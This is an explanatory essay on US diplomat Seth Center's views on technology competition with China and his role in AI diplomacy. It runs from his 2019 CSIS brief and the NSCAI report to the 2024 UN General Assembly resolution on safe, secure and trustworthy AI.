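# Seth Center on AI Diplomacy and Technology Competition with China

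## Who Seth Center is and why he treats technology as a contest between states

Seth Center is an American historian and former official who helped build the State Department's capacity to deal with artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies under President Joe Biden. He was deputy envoy, and later acting envoy, in the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology (S/TECH), which opened in January 2023. "Critical and emerging technologies" is the US government's term for technologies it considers vital to security and prosperity, such as AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. Center approaches them through strategic competition, the long-term rivalry between states for military, economic and political advantage, short of war. He has also argued publicly that the risks of AI need to be discussed with every country, including China. Whether those two positions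 are consistent depends largely on what he thinks the competition is about, which he explained most fully in 2019.

### A historian in government

Center earned a bachelor's degree in history and government at Cornell and a doctorate in diplomatic history at the University of Virginia. He then worked as a historian at the State Department, doing research that policymakers could use. His subjects, according to CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that later hired him), included the Iraq War, stabilization after conflicts and the organization of American diplomacy. In the autumn of 2016 he joined the staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defense policy, to document the Obama administration's main initiatives. He stayed on under Donald Trump and was the council's director for National Security Strategy and History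 from 2017 to 2019. In that post he helped conceive and write the 2017 National Security Strategy, in which the Trump administration put rivalry with China and Russia near the center of American policy.

CSIS then made him director of its Project on History and Strategy, which practiced applied history, the study of past cases to inform present decisions. For one event, *China, the United States, and the Cold War*, the project invited historians to weigh the merits and pitfalls of comparing the U.S.-China rivalry with the U.S.-Soviet one.

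Center moved into AI policy with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body that Congress set up to advise on AI and national security. He was a senior advisor there and led the writing of its 2021 final report, according to Sunnylands' *Dr. Seth Center*, an official biography from his time as acting envoy. He was also a senior advisor at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private successor to the commission, and served on the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, where he helped develop the department's strategic framework for cyberspace and emerging technology. By May 2024 he was acting special envoy and one of the two leaders of the American delegation to the Geneva talks with China, according to *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024).

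Center has thus worked on national security for three presidents of two parties. His premise about technology was not the property of one administration.

### Which words are his

Center has published little under his own name for someone with his career. There are three kinds of evidence for his views, and some are more reliable than others.

The best evidence of Center's views is his signed writing, mainly *Tech-Politik*, a 2019 CSIS brief he wrote with Emma Bates, a research associate on his project. CSIS printed it with a notice that the views are solely theirs. Neither was speaking for a government, so they had no obligation to defend a policy. The brief is still imperfect evidence of what Center himself thinks, because he shared the authorship and because it grew out of private roundtables with five historians, whose expertise informs many of its judgments about the past. But the premise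 about competition with China appears in the opening, where Center and Bates speak for themselves.

Official remarks are weaker evidence of what a person believes. They show what Center was willing to defend in public, but an envoy's job is to present his government's position, however much or little he agrees with it. The fullest example is Nextgov's *US has shared AI security interests with ‘every country around the world’* (2024), a news report on a conversation that *Foreign Policy* hosted in February of that year. It quotes Center as saying that AI safety "truly needs to be a global conversation". The broader claim that competing over technology is compatible with safeguarding human rights is the reporter's paraphrase, so its exact wording is not a reliable guide to Center's views.

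Institutional texts are the best evidence of what the government and its advisers thought, but the weakest evidence about Center himself. The commission's report is harder to judge because he led the writing, which would have given him some say over its phrasing and the order of its argument. But the conclusions belonged to the 15 commissioners, who debated them and reached a consensus. NSCAI's *Staff List* names Center as one of two senior advisors, alongside nearly thirty research staff and almost sixty outside contributors. No source identifies which passages he wrote in the report, the 2017 National Security Strategy, or S/TECH's mission statement.

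On 31 May 2023, Center gave the keynote at a George Washington University event, *Science and Technology Diplomacy* (2023), whose full title continues "in the Context of the United States' New Techno-Industrial Strategy". The panel that followed included science counselors from the European Union's delegation and the Japanese embassy, so allies were discussing American industrial policy. The keynote might have added a good deal to this record, but the university's event page lists the speakers and offers a recording without summarizing what he said. The event's title isn't evidence of what Center argued, since the organizers may have chosen it.

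### The premise of 2019

Center and Bates open the CSIS brief by calling technology "the most complicated and central challenge" of the competition between the United States and China. They give three reasons why it is central and one why it is complicated.

The military reason is that a state's ability to put emerging technology to military use affects the balance of military power. The economic reason is that innovation, they write, "drives the modern economy and serves as the foundation of national power", which makes it the source of the wealth that pays for everything else, including the armed forces. The political reason is that scientific breakthroughs offer a tangible measure of progress in a competition between systems of government, and are "symbols of national vitality" in the contest for world opinion. If all this is right, a country that falls behind in technology loses ground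 in military power, wealth and prestige at once.

The rivalry is complicated because American and Chinese researchers work together, companies in each country depend on the other, and some of the sectors with the deepest ties also hold strategically important secrets. Policymakers therefore have to weigh economic opportunity against strategic risk case by case, which Center and Bates expected to be difficult. They also didn't think the trend favored the United States. China had gained through central planning, heavy state spending and selective participation in the international system, which included buying, investing in and stealing foreign intellectual property. Meanwhile, American federal support for research had been falling since before the end of the Cold War. They saw "a realistic prospect" of the United States falling behind in areas of innovation that matter for defense.

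The links in this chain are not equally strong. The military link depends on the word "harness", because the balance shifts only when a state can use a technology, and a state may invent something and then fail to field it. The prestige link depends on the audience. Center and Bates describe how Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, had political effects out of all proportion to its military significance. The economic link is probably the soundest, but it least resembles a contest. Military advantage is relative, so one side's gain is the other's loss, whereas a new drug from a Chinese laboratory can leave Americans better off. The premise therefore makes a stronger case for rivalry where a technology has military uses than where it does not. Center and Bates did not try to settle how much of AI belongs in the military category. Their opening is about technology in general and does not mention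 AI.

### The commission's version

Two years later, the commissioners applied the same reasoning to AI in stronger language. In the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, they called America's technological predominance "the backbone of its economic and military power" and judged it to be under threat for the first time since the Second World War. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, connected this to politics and wrote that "the AI competition is also a values competition." They considered China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications, and they took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade.

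The report gives two reasons why AI should matter more than other technologies. The first is that AI is "dual-use", with civilian and military applications, and the commissioners reasoned that a machine able to perceive, evaluate and act faster than a person gives an advantage in any field. This partly closes the gap in the 2019 premise, because it implies that no one can separate AI's military uses from its civilian ones. The second is that advances in AI "build on themselves", so whoever moves first gains significantly. Such a lead would grow over time, unlike a lead in shipbuilding, for example, which might only persist.

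Schmidt and Work observe, however, that AI is often open-source and "diffusing rapidly". If rivals can copy an advance within months, being first is worth much less. In their letter, they partly answer this by saying that tools spread, but the computing power and data needed for frontier work keep growing, so only a few large companies and powerful states may be able to make the biggest breakthroughs. That distinction seems reasonable, and it means the case for a lasting lead depends heavily on chips and computing. The commissioners' recommendations reflect this. They wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced semiconductors and to coordinate export controls on chipmaking equipment with allies. They also wanted non-defense spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Several commissioners came from companies that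 sell computing to the government, so readers may want to slightly discount the enthusiasm for spending.

The political link also changed between the two texts. For Center and Bates it was mostly a matter of prestige, while the commissioners were more concerned with the equipment itself. In *A Favorable International Technology Order*, NSCAI's chapter on foreign policy, they warned that countries relying on Chinese-built infrastructure give Beijing leverage over them, and that easy access to digital tools could entrench repressive governments and tempt democratic ones. This mechanism is more concrete than national vitality, and diplomats can respond to it by offering other countries an alternative.

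Although the commissioners talked of winning, they did not propose a complete break with China. Jodi Xu Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post* that they believed the United States could compete without ending collaborative AI research or cutting off all technology commerce. They also wanted Washington to set up venues for discussing with its competitors how AI affects crisis stability, and to seek commitments from Russia and China that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Center led the writing of the report, which combined competition with talks years before he defended that approach as an official. This suggests that the idea may have been his, but doesn't establish it.

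Staff at the Special Competitive Studies Project made a similar argument in *Remaking U.S. Global Leadership in the Age of Technology Competition*. They described a long-term competition between open, democratic societies and closed, authoritarian ones, and wrote that "Technology is power, reach, and influence". Center advised the organization, but nothing indicates that he wrote the chapter.

### An office for rivalry and for allies

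In its foreign policy chapter, NSCAI found that the State Department had no clear lead for emerging technology, and reported that allies regularly did not know which senior official to call about AI, quantum computing or biotechnology. The commissioners believed the United States could not counter authoritarian rivals alone, so this was a serious problem for them. They proposed an Emerging Technology Coalition of like-minded countries, which would work together on issues including technical standards, joint research, export controls and the screening of foreign investment.

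S/TECH addressed the complaint, at least in part. Secretary of State Antony Blinken created it as part of a wider modernization program, and the State Department's *Establishing the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023) gave as a reason that "the competition to develop and deploy foundational technologies is intensifying". The same announcement, dated 3 January, named Center deputy envoy, to set up and build out the office. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, noted that the envoy post above him was initially vacant and that the department had not defined how S/TECH would relate to its existing science adviser's office. Center reported to Deputy Secretary Wendy Sherman through Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador at large for cyberspace and digital policy, according to FedScoop's *State Department launches special envoy focused on diplomacy and emerging tech*.

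The office's mission statement, as it appeared on the State Department's *Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* page in March 2023, began with the aim of an international strategy that "furthers its competitive advantages", referring to the United States. It then made S/TECH the department's focal point both "for strategic competition and for cooperation with allies and partners". Giving both jobs to one office makes sense if cooperation is largely a means of competing. An ally can undermine export controls by continuing to sell the restricted technology, and a technical standard is of little use if only one country adopts it.

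Fick explained the reasoning to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that November. In his *Statement for the Record*, Fick (2023) argued that traditional measures of strength such as GDP and military capacity are "increasingly downstream" of a country's ability to innovate in core technologies, and that in geopolitical competition "tech is the game". His claim that technology drives other kinds of power is stronger than the 2019 premise, in which Center and Bates mostly claimed that technology feeds them. No source shows Center using Fick's formulation.

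The mission statement mentions cooperation only with allies and partners. But in February 2024, Center said the United States had shared interests in managing AI's risks "not just with China, but every country around the world", according to Nextgov. American diplomats were already seeking a UN resolution on AI at the time.

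## What he takes from the history of earlier technology races

Center uses history most fully in *Tech-Politik*, his 2019 CSIS brief with Emma Bates. The five historians at its roundtables were Emily Gibson of the National Science Foundation, Michael Gordin of Princeton, William Hitchcock of Virginia, Ian Johnson of Notre Dame and Margaret O'Mara of the University of Washington. Most of the brief is about the early Cold War, when Washington was learning to pay for science in peacetime. But the most instructive case for dealing with a rival is the secret military cooperation between Germany and the Soviet Union in the 1920s.

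### Analogies that don't quite fit

Center and Bates hold that no past rivalry fully matches the one between the United States and China. They still find comparisons useful, because similarities can suggest lessons and differences can show "what a current competition is not". Gordin likewise argued in his seminar that seeing how little the early Soviet-American scientific contest resembles today's helps show what is distinctive about the present problem.

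In 1986, Ernest May and Richard Neustadt told policymakers to look for the crucial differences between past and present as well as the similarities, according to Elizabeth Samet's essay *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?* in Kritik Bakış. Center's program at CSIS revived this advice for a practical reason. According to the program's own description, *Project on History and Strategy*, officials with little time fall back on platitudes such as "a new Marshall Plan". Historians were supposed to have better comparisons ready before the officials needed them.

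This rule gives no way to tell which differences matter, so a writer can keep the lessons he likes and dismiss the rest by pointing to differences. Center and Bates mostly avoid this, and some of the differences they find between the Soviet Union and China are uncomfortable for an American reader.

### Sputnik and the plans that already existed

In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had led the government's wartime research office, proposed that federal support for science continue in peacetime. Congress took five years to create the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research and science education. Few members opposed the aim, but they fought over where the grants would go, who would own the patents and who would control the agency. In 1952 the NSF had $3.5 million, barely enough to staff its building, while the Defense Department spent about $1 billion on research.

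Fear of the Soviet Union alone did not change this. Several powerful members of Congress, including the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, saw the NSF's education work as a federal takeover of local schools. Then in 1955 the foundation published *Soviet Professional Manpower*, a detailed study of Soviet progress in education and science. Congress responded with $40 million and an eightfold increase in the education budget. Center and Bates conclude that specific data can persuade legislators when a general sense of threat does not. The timing supports them, though they don't show whose votes the study changed. The NSF's budget reached hundreds of millions of dollars a year only in the 1960s, after Sputnik.

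A "Sputnik moment" is a rival's technical success that shocks a country into investing. Americans worried about China often wished for one in 2019, and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the country was already in one. Center and Bates think the wish rests on a misreading of 1957. Both superpowers had announced they would orbit a satellite within the year, so Sputnik's launch surprised nobody who was paying attention. The United States could have launched one a year earlier if President Eisenhower had made it a priority. He preferred to develop missiles, and American missiles were more advanced than anything Sputnik demonstrated. The launch even helped him in one respect, because he wanted countries to treat space as neutral ground for research.

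Eisenhower misjudged the politics of Sputnik. He was already dealing with a recession, a health crisis and the forced integration of a school in Little Rock, and his opponents could now blame his thrift for a Soviet victory. He pushed for more spending on missiles, research and science education only after the satellite had become a referendum on his leadership. Congress could then move quickly because officials had already been developing the student loans and graduate fellowships that went into the National Defense Education Act of 1958, and NASA existed "in almost all but name".

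Brian Weeden, writing for CSIS in 2021, gives Sputnik more credit than Center and Bates do, listing NASA, the education act and the agency that became DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, among its results. Center and Bates agree that the launch released the money, and deny only that it produced the ideas. Nobody can show what Congress would have passed without it. Their account is more useful to a government, however, because officials can't create a shock like Sputnik but can draft plans before one happens. NSCAI's 2021 report, Center's next major project, contained a large set of such plans, although no source shows him describing it that way.

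The brief's conclusion about Sputnik also complicates its premise that technology is central to the rivalry with China. Center and Bates judge that the Soviet system would have decayed and collapsed whatever American scientists achieved. They take seriously Eisenhower's fear that a crash program would damage the economy, and think he might have looked prescient if the 1958 recession had lasted. So they want the United States to fund research because it strengthens the economy, not because a space program won the Cold War. This reason is sound but would hold even if China were not a rival.

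### Public money with and without central planning

Silicon Valley is Center and Bates's main evidence that this kind of spending is worthwhile. They point out that the defense contractor Lockheed was the valley's largest employer from the mid-1950s to the late 1980s, and that the government was buying computing technology long before it had a commercial market. The popular story that entrepreneurs built the valley from their garages without government help leaves this out. In the 1960s the moon program needed light, powerful transistors, a local specialty. Stanford's provost, Fred Terman, pursued federal contracts and persuaded young computing companies to move nearby. DARPA and the NSF funded the graduate work that produced the first Google search engine.

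Washington supplied the money but left much of the management to Stanford and local subcontractors. Other policies also helped, including California's ban on non-compete clauses, which made it easier for ideas to spread between firms. Center and Bates conclude from this that "throwing money at the problem" is underrated, as long as the spending is decentralized. One success can't establish that rule, and they don't examine places where federal money failed to produce a Silicon Valley. They also concede that the best data scientists used to be spread across government and business, but by 2019 almost all of them worked in business. The government therefore has less influence over AI as a customer than it had over transistors.

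The Soviet Union, by contrast, centralized. Its leaders could move experts by force and direct capital and slave labor into huge projects such as the atomic bomb and the space program. Soviet scientists excelled in mathematics and geology, and by 1991 the country had the largest scientific community in the world. A researcher with a powerful sponsor could also pursue an unpopular idea for years, which is harder under peer review.

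But the Soviet state's mistakes were as large as its projects, and hard to reverse. In 1948 it banned genetic research, so the country missed much of the benefit of molecular biology and hybrid crops. In the 1960s, fearing they had fallen behind in computing, Soviet planners gave up broad research and put their resources into copying IBM's 360 computer. They assumed computers would improve at the steady pace of earlier technologies, but computers improved much faster, and the decision crippled the Soviet computer industry.

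Center and Bates think Chinese planning may not fail the way Soviet planning did. The Soviet Union had to concentrate its bets partly because it was poor. China has a competitive, dynamic economy and close scientific ties with the United States, and a state with so much money might "make huge mistakes and still achieve equally huge successes".

Later evidence mostly supports their caution. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party describe developers that sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidized computing. Citing federal investigations, the chairs also say that major Chinese developers harvested the outputs of American models to copy their abilities. This is a form of copying, but it hasn't left China as far behind as copying IBM's machine left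 the Soviet Union. The chairs no longer consider Chinese models safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

### Two outcasts rearm each other

The brief's one case from outside the Cold War begins with the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany after the First World War. The German army wanted somewhere to build and test weapons in secret. Soviet leaders wanted German technology and capital to develop their economy and modernize the Red Army. The two states were ideological enemies with conflicting long-term interests, but both hated the postwar settlement and each could provide what the other wanted.

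Germany and the Soviet Union began cautiously by trading goods that had both civilian and military uses. They then produced aircraft and artillery, and later trained together at shared bases. The German army arranged all this without the knowledge of its civilian government, which it involved only later. 255 German firms, including most of the major ones, did military business with the Soviet Union in violation of the Treaty of Versailles. Within 15 years, the Soviets went from making no aircraft to supplying the world's largest air force, and as many as 55 percent of their tanks depended on parts from German factories. Germany gained weapons production abroad and a generation of officers with Soviet training.

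The arrangement stopped when Hitler came to power, partly because the Germans no longer needed help to hide their rearmament. Some of it resumed quickly after the two countries signed a pact in 1939, but Germany invaded the Soviet Union two years later. Center and Bates compare this with the American decision to arm the Afghan mujahideen, as examples of how a state can strengthen a future enemy by giving or accepting help for an immediate benefit.

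They also draw a lesson from both countries' exclusion from the international order. Exclusion made trade between the two harder for other states to police, and it gave them a common enemy, which mattered more to them than their own rivalry.

Their account also allows for another explanation, weak enforcement. Britain and France controlled exports from their own territory but did not try to stop trade between Germany and the Soviet Union, though its scale made it hard to hide. If exclusion was the mistake, governments should try to bring rivals under shared rules, but if weak enforcement was, they should tighten controls and watch third countries more closely. Inclusion might have achieved little with the German army, which was determined to rearm and recover territory in France and Poland.

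Center and Bates do not apply the exclusion lesson to China by name. One could infer from it that American export controls will push China and Russia to supply each other, but the comparison is loose because interwar Germany and the Soviet Union were outcasts and China, as the brief describes it, is not. The case is probably a better warning against isolating several countries at once than against denying one country a particular technology.

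Center and Bates returned the following year to the question of who belongs to an international order and who makes it. Their collection *After Disruption* contains essays by seven historians on how states had rebuilt order after wars, revolutions and pandemics, from the Peace of Westphalia to the 1970s. They asked the contributors whether small states can shape an order, and whether it comes from a master plan or from improvised responses to specific problems. The essays' arguments are the historians' own. The introductory summary's lesson for Americans is that the appeal of democracy and free markets depends on whether they and their allies "prove worthy of emulation and capable of adaptation", and that others will have an alternative ready if they don't.

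### How long countries would keep buying from China

Center and Bates do apply a second lesson from the Soviet-German case to China, that "ideology is not everything". They saw liberal democracies accepting Chinese investment and technology that came with political leverage, even though their leaders would generally not want to live in a Chinese-led order. They advised Americans to plan for this to continue "far longer than seems rational".

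Almost seven years later, it was happening inside the United States. The House chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run or adapt the model on their own computers. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies were using the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

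According to figures from the investigation reported in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each, though neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything.

Garbarino and Moolenaar see a precedent in the Chinese telecom suppliers Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about both companies in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying their equipment for years because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The carriers' decision to keep buying after a clear warning is close to what Center and Bates expected.

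Whether it "seems" irrational depends on whose interests one considers. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes a July letter to DoorDash in which the two chairs acknowledged that Chinese models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customization. A company that takes a good free product acts sensibly. The danger, if there is one, comes from thousands of companies doing so at once, and no single company has much reason to prevent that. In interwar Germany and the Soviet Union, by contrast, the governments that took the short-term benefit also bore the long-term risk.

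The leverage is also weaker than it was with telecom equipment. Once a company has downloaded a model, the developer can't easily take it back, and Airbnb runs its versions on servers in the United States. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, a much smaller burden than a $5 billion removal program. The chairs reply that the terms are changing. Some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If that happens, companies could keep the models they have but would stop receiving improvements, which would soon matter because the field moves so fast.

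The House investigation supports the forecast only in part, because it covered firms and Center and Bates were writing about states. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Cotton's office says that foreign customers are also moving to Chinese models as a "good enough" alternative. That is closer to the original claim, but it still doesn't show what governments are choosing. The forecast also has no end date, so it would be hard to prove wrong. Its main value is as advice to planners not to expect warnings about China to outweigh a good price. The chairs seem to agree, since they recommend building an American open-weight alternative as well as imposing restrictions.

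### The missing comparison with nuclear weapons

In the 2019 brief, Center and Bates use the Soviet bomb only as an example of what a centralized state could build by mobilizing people and money. They do not discuss arms control there or offer it as a model for AI, though people who write about AI and great powers often compare AI with nuclear weapons.

No direct comparison between AI and nuclear weapons turns up in his later public remarks either, including Nextgov's account of his February 2024 remarks. In the U.S. Department of State's *Digital Press Briefing* (2024), the transcript of a September call with African journalists, he called AI "a unique global technology". He may have drawn the comparison in his 2023 keynote at George Washington University, for which there is no transcript. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes the agreement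 that President Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2024 as keeping decisions on nuclear launches with humans. That agreement concerns the use of AI in nuclear forces and implies nothing about whether AI resembles a nuclear weapon.

Leaving out the comparison with nuclear weapons was probably wise. Iskander Rehman, a defense analyst, examines it in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, focusing on superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than humans in every cognitive field. He finds the comparison partly useful because both technologies could cause catastrophe and because Cold War strategists thought harder than anyone about how rivals can live with a shared danger.

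But Rehman finds several differences that matter for diplomacy. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and nothing similar would reveal that a rival had built a superintelligence. Private companies lead AI development, often in the open, whereas governments isolated their bomb scientists. Arms control also relied on each side knowing the other's arsenal in detail. Unlike a bomb, a very capable AI would have aims of its own, which its builders would have to keep compatible with theirs.

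Rehman adds that AI's effects may arrive slowly, as electricity's did, because countries need time to absorb a general-purpose technology. That point looks weaker after the House investigation, which found that foreign models were spreading through American companies, which had to do little more than download them.

Center's own description of AI fits Rehman's doubts. In the September 2024 briefing, he told journalists that people were tuning open-source AI for local problems on "very small computing infrastructure", and that useful systems would probably need much less computing power than he and others had first imagined. He meant this as good news for African countries with few data centers, but it also makes AI harder to control the way governments control nuclear material, because inspectors can't account for software that a startup can copy and adapt on modest hardware. Training the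 most advanced models still takes enormous data centers, which are easier to find, so a nuclear-style agreement might work for those models even if it could not cover the rest.

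## How he sought to build AI norms, from the G7 to the United Nations

In early 2024, Center described a kind of diplomacy that required much less of governments than arms control does. He and his colleagues wanted to establish norms, which are shared expectations about how states or companies should behave and need not be legally binding. A government can accept a norm without letting anyone inspect its data centers, so norms are fairly quick to agree on. But it is hard to tell whether they change what anyone does.

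### From one country to 193

At *Foreign Policy*'s event that February, Center said American officials had "thought geometrically about expanding the strategy from a domestic approach", one that balanced AI's promise against its peril. Nextgov reported that he gave the example of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, which the State Department had worked to align on the misuse of AI. He also confirmed that the United States was taking part in work on a UN resolution. The article also mentions the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Center did not list these as steps, but they form four groups of increasing size: the United States alone, the G7, the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the European Union, and all 193 members of the UN. Each group has between four and seven times as many countries as the one before, which is roughly geometric growth.

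American diplomats took similar ideas to several groups at nearly the same time, without waiting for one to finish. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and the G7 leaders welcomed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers the same day. The Bletchley summit followed in November, and by December American diplomats were working on the UN text.

The ideas weakened on their way to the United Nations, most visibly on safety testing. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a legal analysis published for the American Society of International Law, describes what each group agreed. Biden's order required developers of powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government. The G7 code was voluntary. At Bletchley, governments agreed on the need for risk-based policies, including safety testing,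 but left the design to each country. The UN text encourages states to promote "effective measures" for testing systems before deployment, "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities.

The wider forums gained legitimacy in return, because most governments had no hand in the G7 code and so have little reason to think of it as their own. The United States also cannot make foreign developers report to it, so any expectation that covers Chinese companies needs China's agreement. The Bletchley summit included China, and the UN added the many countries that use AI but build little of it.

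Center conceded that countries would still write different laws. He spoke of "something like an emerging global consensus, at least at the architectural level", and acknowledged "a real diversity of views" on how to balance risk and opportunity. China's 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, while the EU's AI Act bans social scoring and predictive policing. China and every EU member could accept the UN resolution without changing either law, so a company can't learn much from consensus at the architectural level about what it may do in a particular country.

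### Three months and thousands of edits

Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador to the UN, led the push for the resolution. In Axios' *Scoop* (December 2023), she said the "leading producers of AI systems" had a special obligation to lead on AI. A senior administration official later told reporters that the work took more than three months and involved thousands of edits and feedback from 120 countries, according to FedScoop's *UN passes first standalone AI resolution*. The negotiators started from the definitions of trustworthiness and reliability in Biden's executive order, which also supplied the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy".

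They attached these terms to the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 targets on issues such as poverty, health and education that all UN members had agreed in 2015 to reach by 2030, and on which progress was far behind schedule. A text about development gave poorer countries something to ask for, whereas they might have seen one purely about safety as a rich country's concern, or even as a reason to withhold technology from them. Their suggestions added language on the threat to jobs and the need for electricity and broadband, according to Axios' *Scoop* on the final negotiations. The resolution also calls on states to help developing countries with training, infrastructure and finance.

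The senior official said that leaving out military uses was "a purposeful choice", because the United States wanted a text that every country could accept. The official added that civilian AI deserved its own attention and that other forums were discussing defense. One of those discussions concerned an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 54 countries had endorsed by October 2024. That is far fewer than the UN's 193 members, which suggests that a military clause might have lost the resolution much of its support. The comparison is a little unfair, since governments must actively endorse the declaration but only had to refrain from objecting to the resolution.

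Washington won consensus on a resolution that covers only AI "in the non-military domain", where states have the least reason to compete. Excluding military AI limits the resolution because, as NSCAI's commissioners had stressed, AI is dual-use. The resolution does not specify how to treat a civilian system that also has military uses.

### Who sponsored it

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 21 March 2024, meaning that no state objected and there was no vote. A government with doubts may stay quiet, so consensus does not show that all 193 members supported the resolution, although the Associated Press took it that way in PBS's *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is* (2024).

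Co-sponsorship is a better measure of enthusiasm. The 11 March draft of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) lists 55 sponsors, including the United States but neither China nor Russia. By the day before adoption, there were 97. On the day of adoption, the White House said there were more than 120. The Associated Press counted 123 in addition to the United States, one more than the UN's sponsor lists give.

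China was among the countries that signed on late, after Thomas-Greenfield had worked since December to win its support. GZERO Media (2024) named both China and Russia among the 123 supporters, but Russia does not appear on the UN's sponsor lists. The discrepancy may arise because a country can accept a text without sponsoring it. The senior official said American diplomats had engaged with Russia and Cuba and included suggestions from them, and neither country blocked the text.

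### What the resolution asks of states

The resolution sets goals and principles but is not legally binding, and it creates no rules, institutions or process for drafting a treaty. Its most demanding passage calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights, but each government decides which systems those are.

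Much of the rest encourages states to act. For example, they should let outsiders report flaws and misuse, and support watermarks or labels on AI-generated content where technically feasible. They should also transfer technology to poorer countries "on mutually agreed terms", so nobody has to share it unwillingly.

Because the text emphasizes development, it warns of discrimination, accidents and malicious use mostly as things that could hold development back. Viviana Munoz Tellez of the South Centre, a research institute that developing countries set up, wrote in *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the text recognizes some of the risks, "though not sufficiently". Her criticism suggests that some poorer countries want to hear about risks as well as opportunity.

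### Center's part in it

Center's documented role was to explain American policy. In February he said the resolution would help make the conversation about AI standards internationally inclusive. On 8 March he spoke about the geopolitics of AI at a seminar for 32 mid-career professionals from the State Department, Congress and technology companies, according to Meridian International Center's *Meridian Convenes American Diplomats, Congressional Staffers, and Tech Industry Leaders* (2024).

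Days before the General Assembly acted, he also took part in a State Department briefing for ambassadors and their deputies from 90 countries. He appeared on a panel of American officials with Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, and Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the government's AI Safety Institute. A second panel included Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Secretary of State Antony Blinken spoke last. CDT's account of the briefing does not include what Center said.

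The timing suggests that the department was looking for co-sponsors, and the list more than doubled between 11 and 21 March. But CDT does not describe the briefing as a recruiting effort, and Thomas-Greenfield's team in New York was asking for support at the same time. Center described the method in public and helped present its results, but no source shows that he drafted the resolution, negotiated its wording or decided to leave out military uses.

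### Broad norms, but no new bodies

Within weeks of the UN adopting the US-led AI resolution without a vote, the United States was arguing that the UN should not build new institutions on it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked a panel of about 38 experts how to govern AI globally. In March 2024 they suggested a scientific panel that would report every six months, an annual meeting of governments, a small AI office in the UN secretariat and a global fund starting with $10 billion. The United States responded in a confidential paper for other governments. Colum Lynch of the development news site Devex saw the paper and reported that the United States called any proposals for new panels, funds or mechanisms "premature" (Lynch, 2024, *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*).

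American officials first wanted to know what existing UN agencies could not do. They suggested that the Food and Agriculture Organization could look at AI and food security, and the World Meteorological Organization at AI and weather forecasting. They doubted that a scientific panel could reach consensus on technical questions. They also wanted companies and researchers to have a say, and did not accept that the UN should be at the center of international work on AI. China wanted the UN to be the main channel for this work, with member states in charge.

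The worry about duplication was reasonable. UNESCO already had ethical guidelines for AI, the International Telecommunication Union already ran an annual AI forum, and both agencies were resisting the secretary-general's plans for the same reason. The case for a fund is harder to dismiss, because the resolution refers to "urgently mobilizing" finance for developing countries, yet a month later the United States, its main sponsor, was calling new funds premature. The United States could answer that money might flow through development banks, but a poorer country that had co-sponsored the resolution for its development clauses could fairly ask when it would receive any money.

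The paper also shows a limit of the method. Countries agreed on the resolution quickly because it did not say who would carry it out, and they disagreed as soon as someone raised that question. No source connects Center to the paper or records his opinion of the experts' proposals.

### China writes its own resolution

On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills and infrastructure to use AI. The resolution urged wealthy countries to close the gap in access, and the United States supported it, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. More than 140 countries sponsored it, more than had sponsored the American resolution.

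China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary. He described the American one as "more general" and China's as focused on capacity-building, Fortune (2024) reported. According to the South China Morning Post, Fu also told reporters that China's resolution was meant to emphasize the UN's role in governing AI because the UN was the "most inclusive organization".

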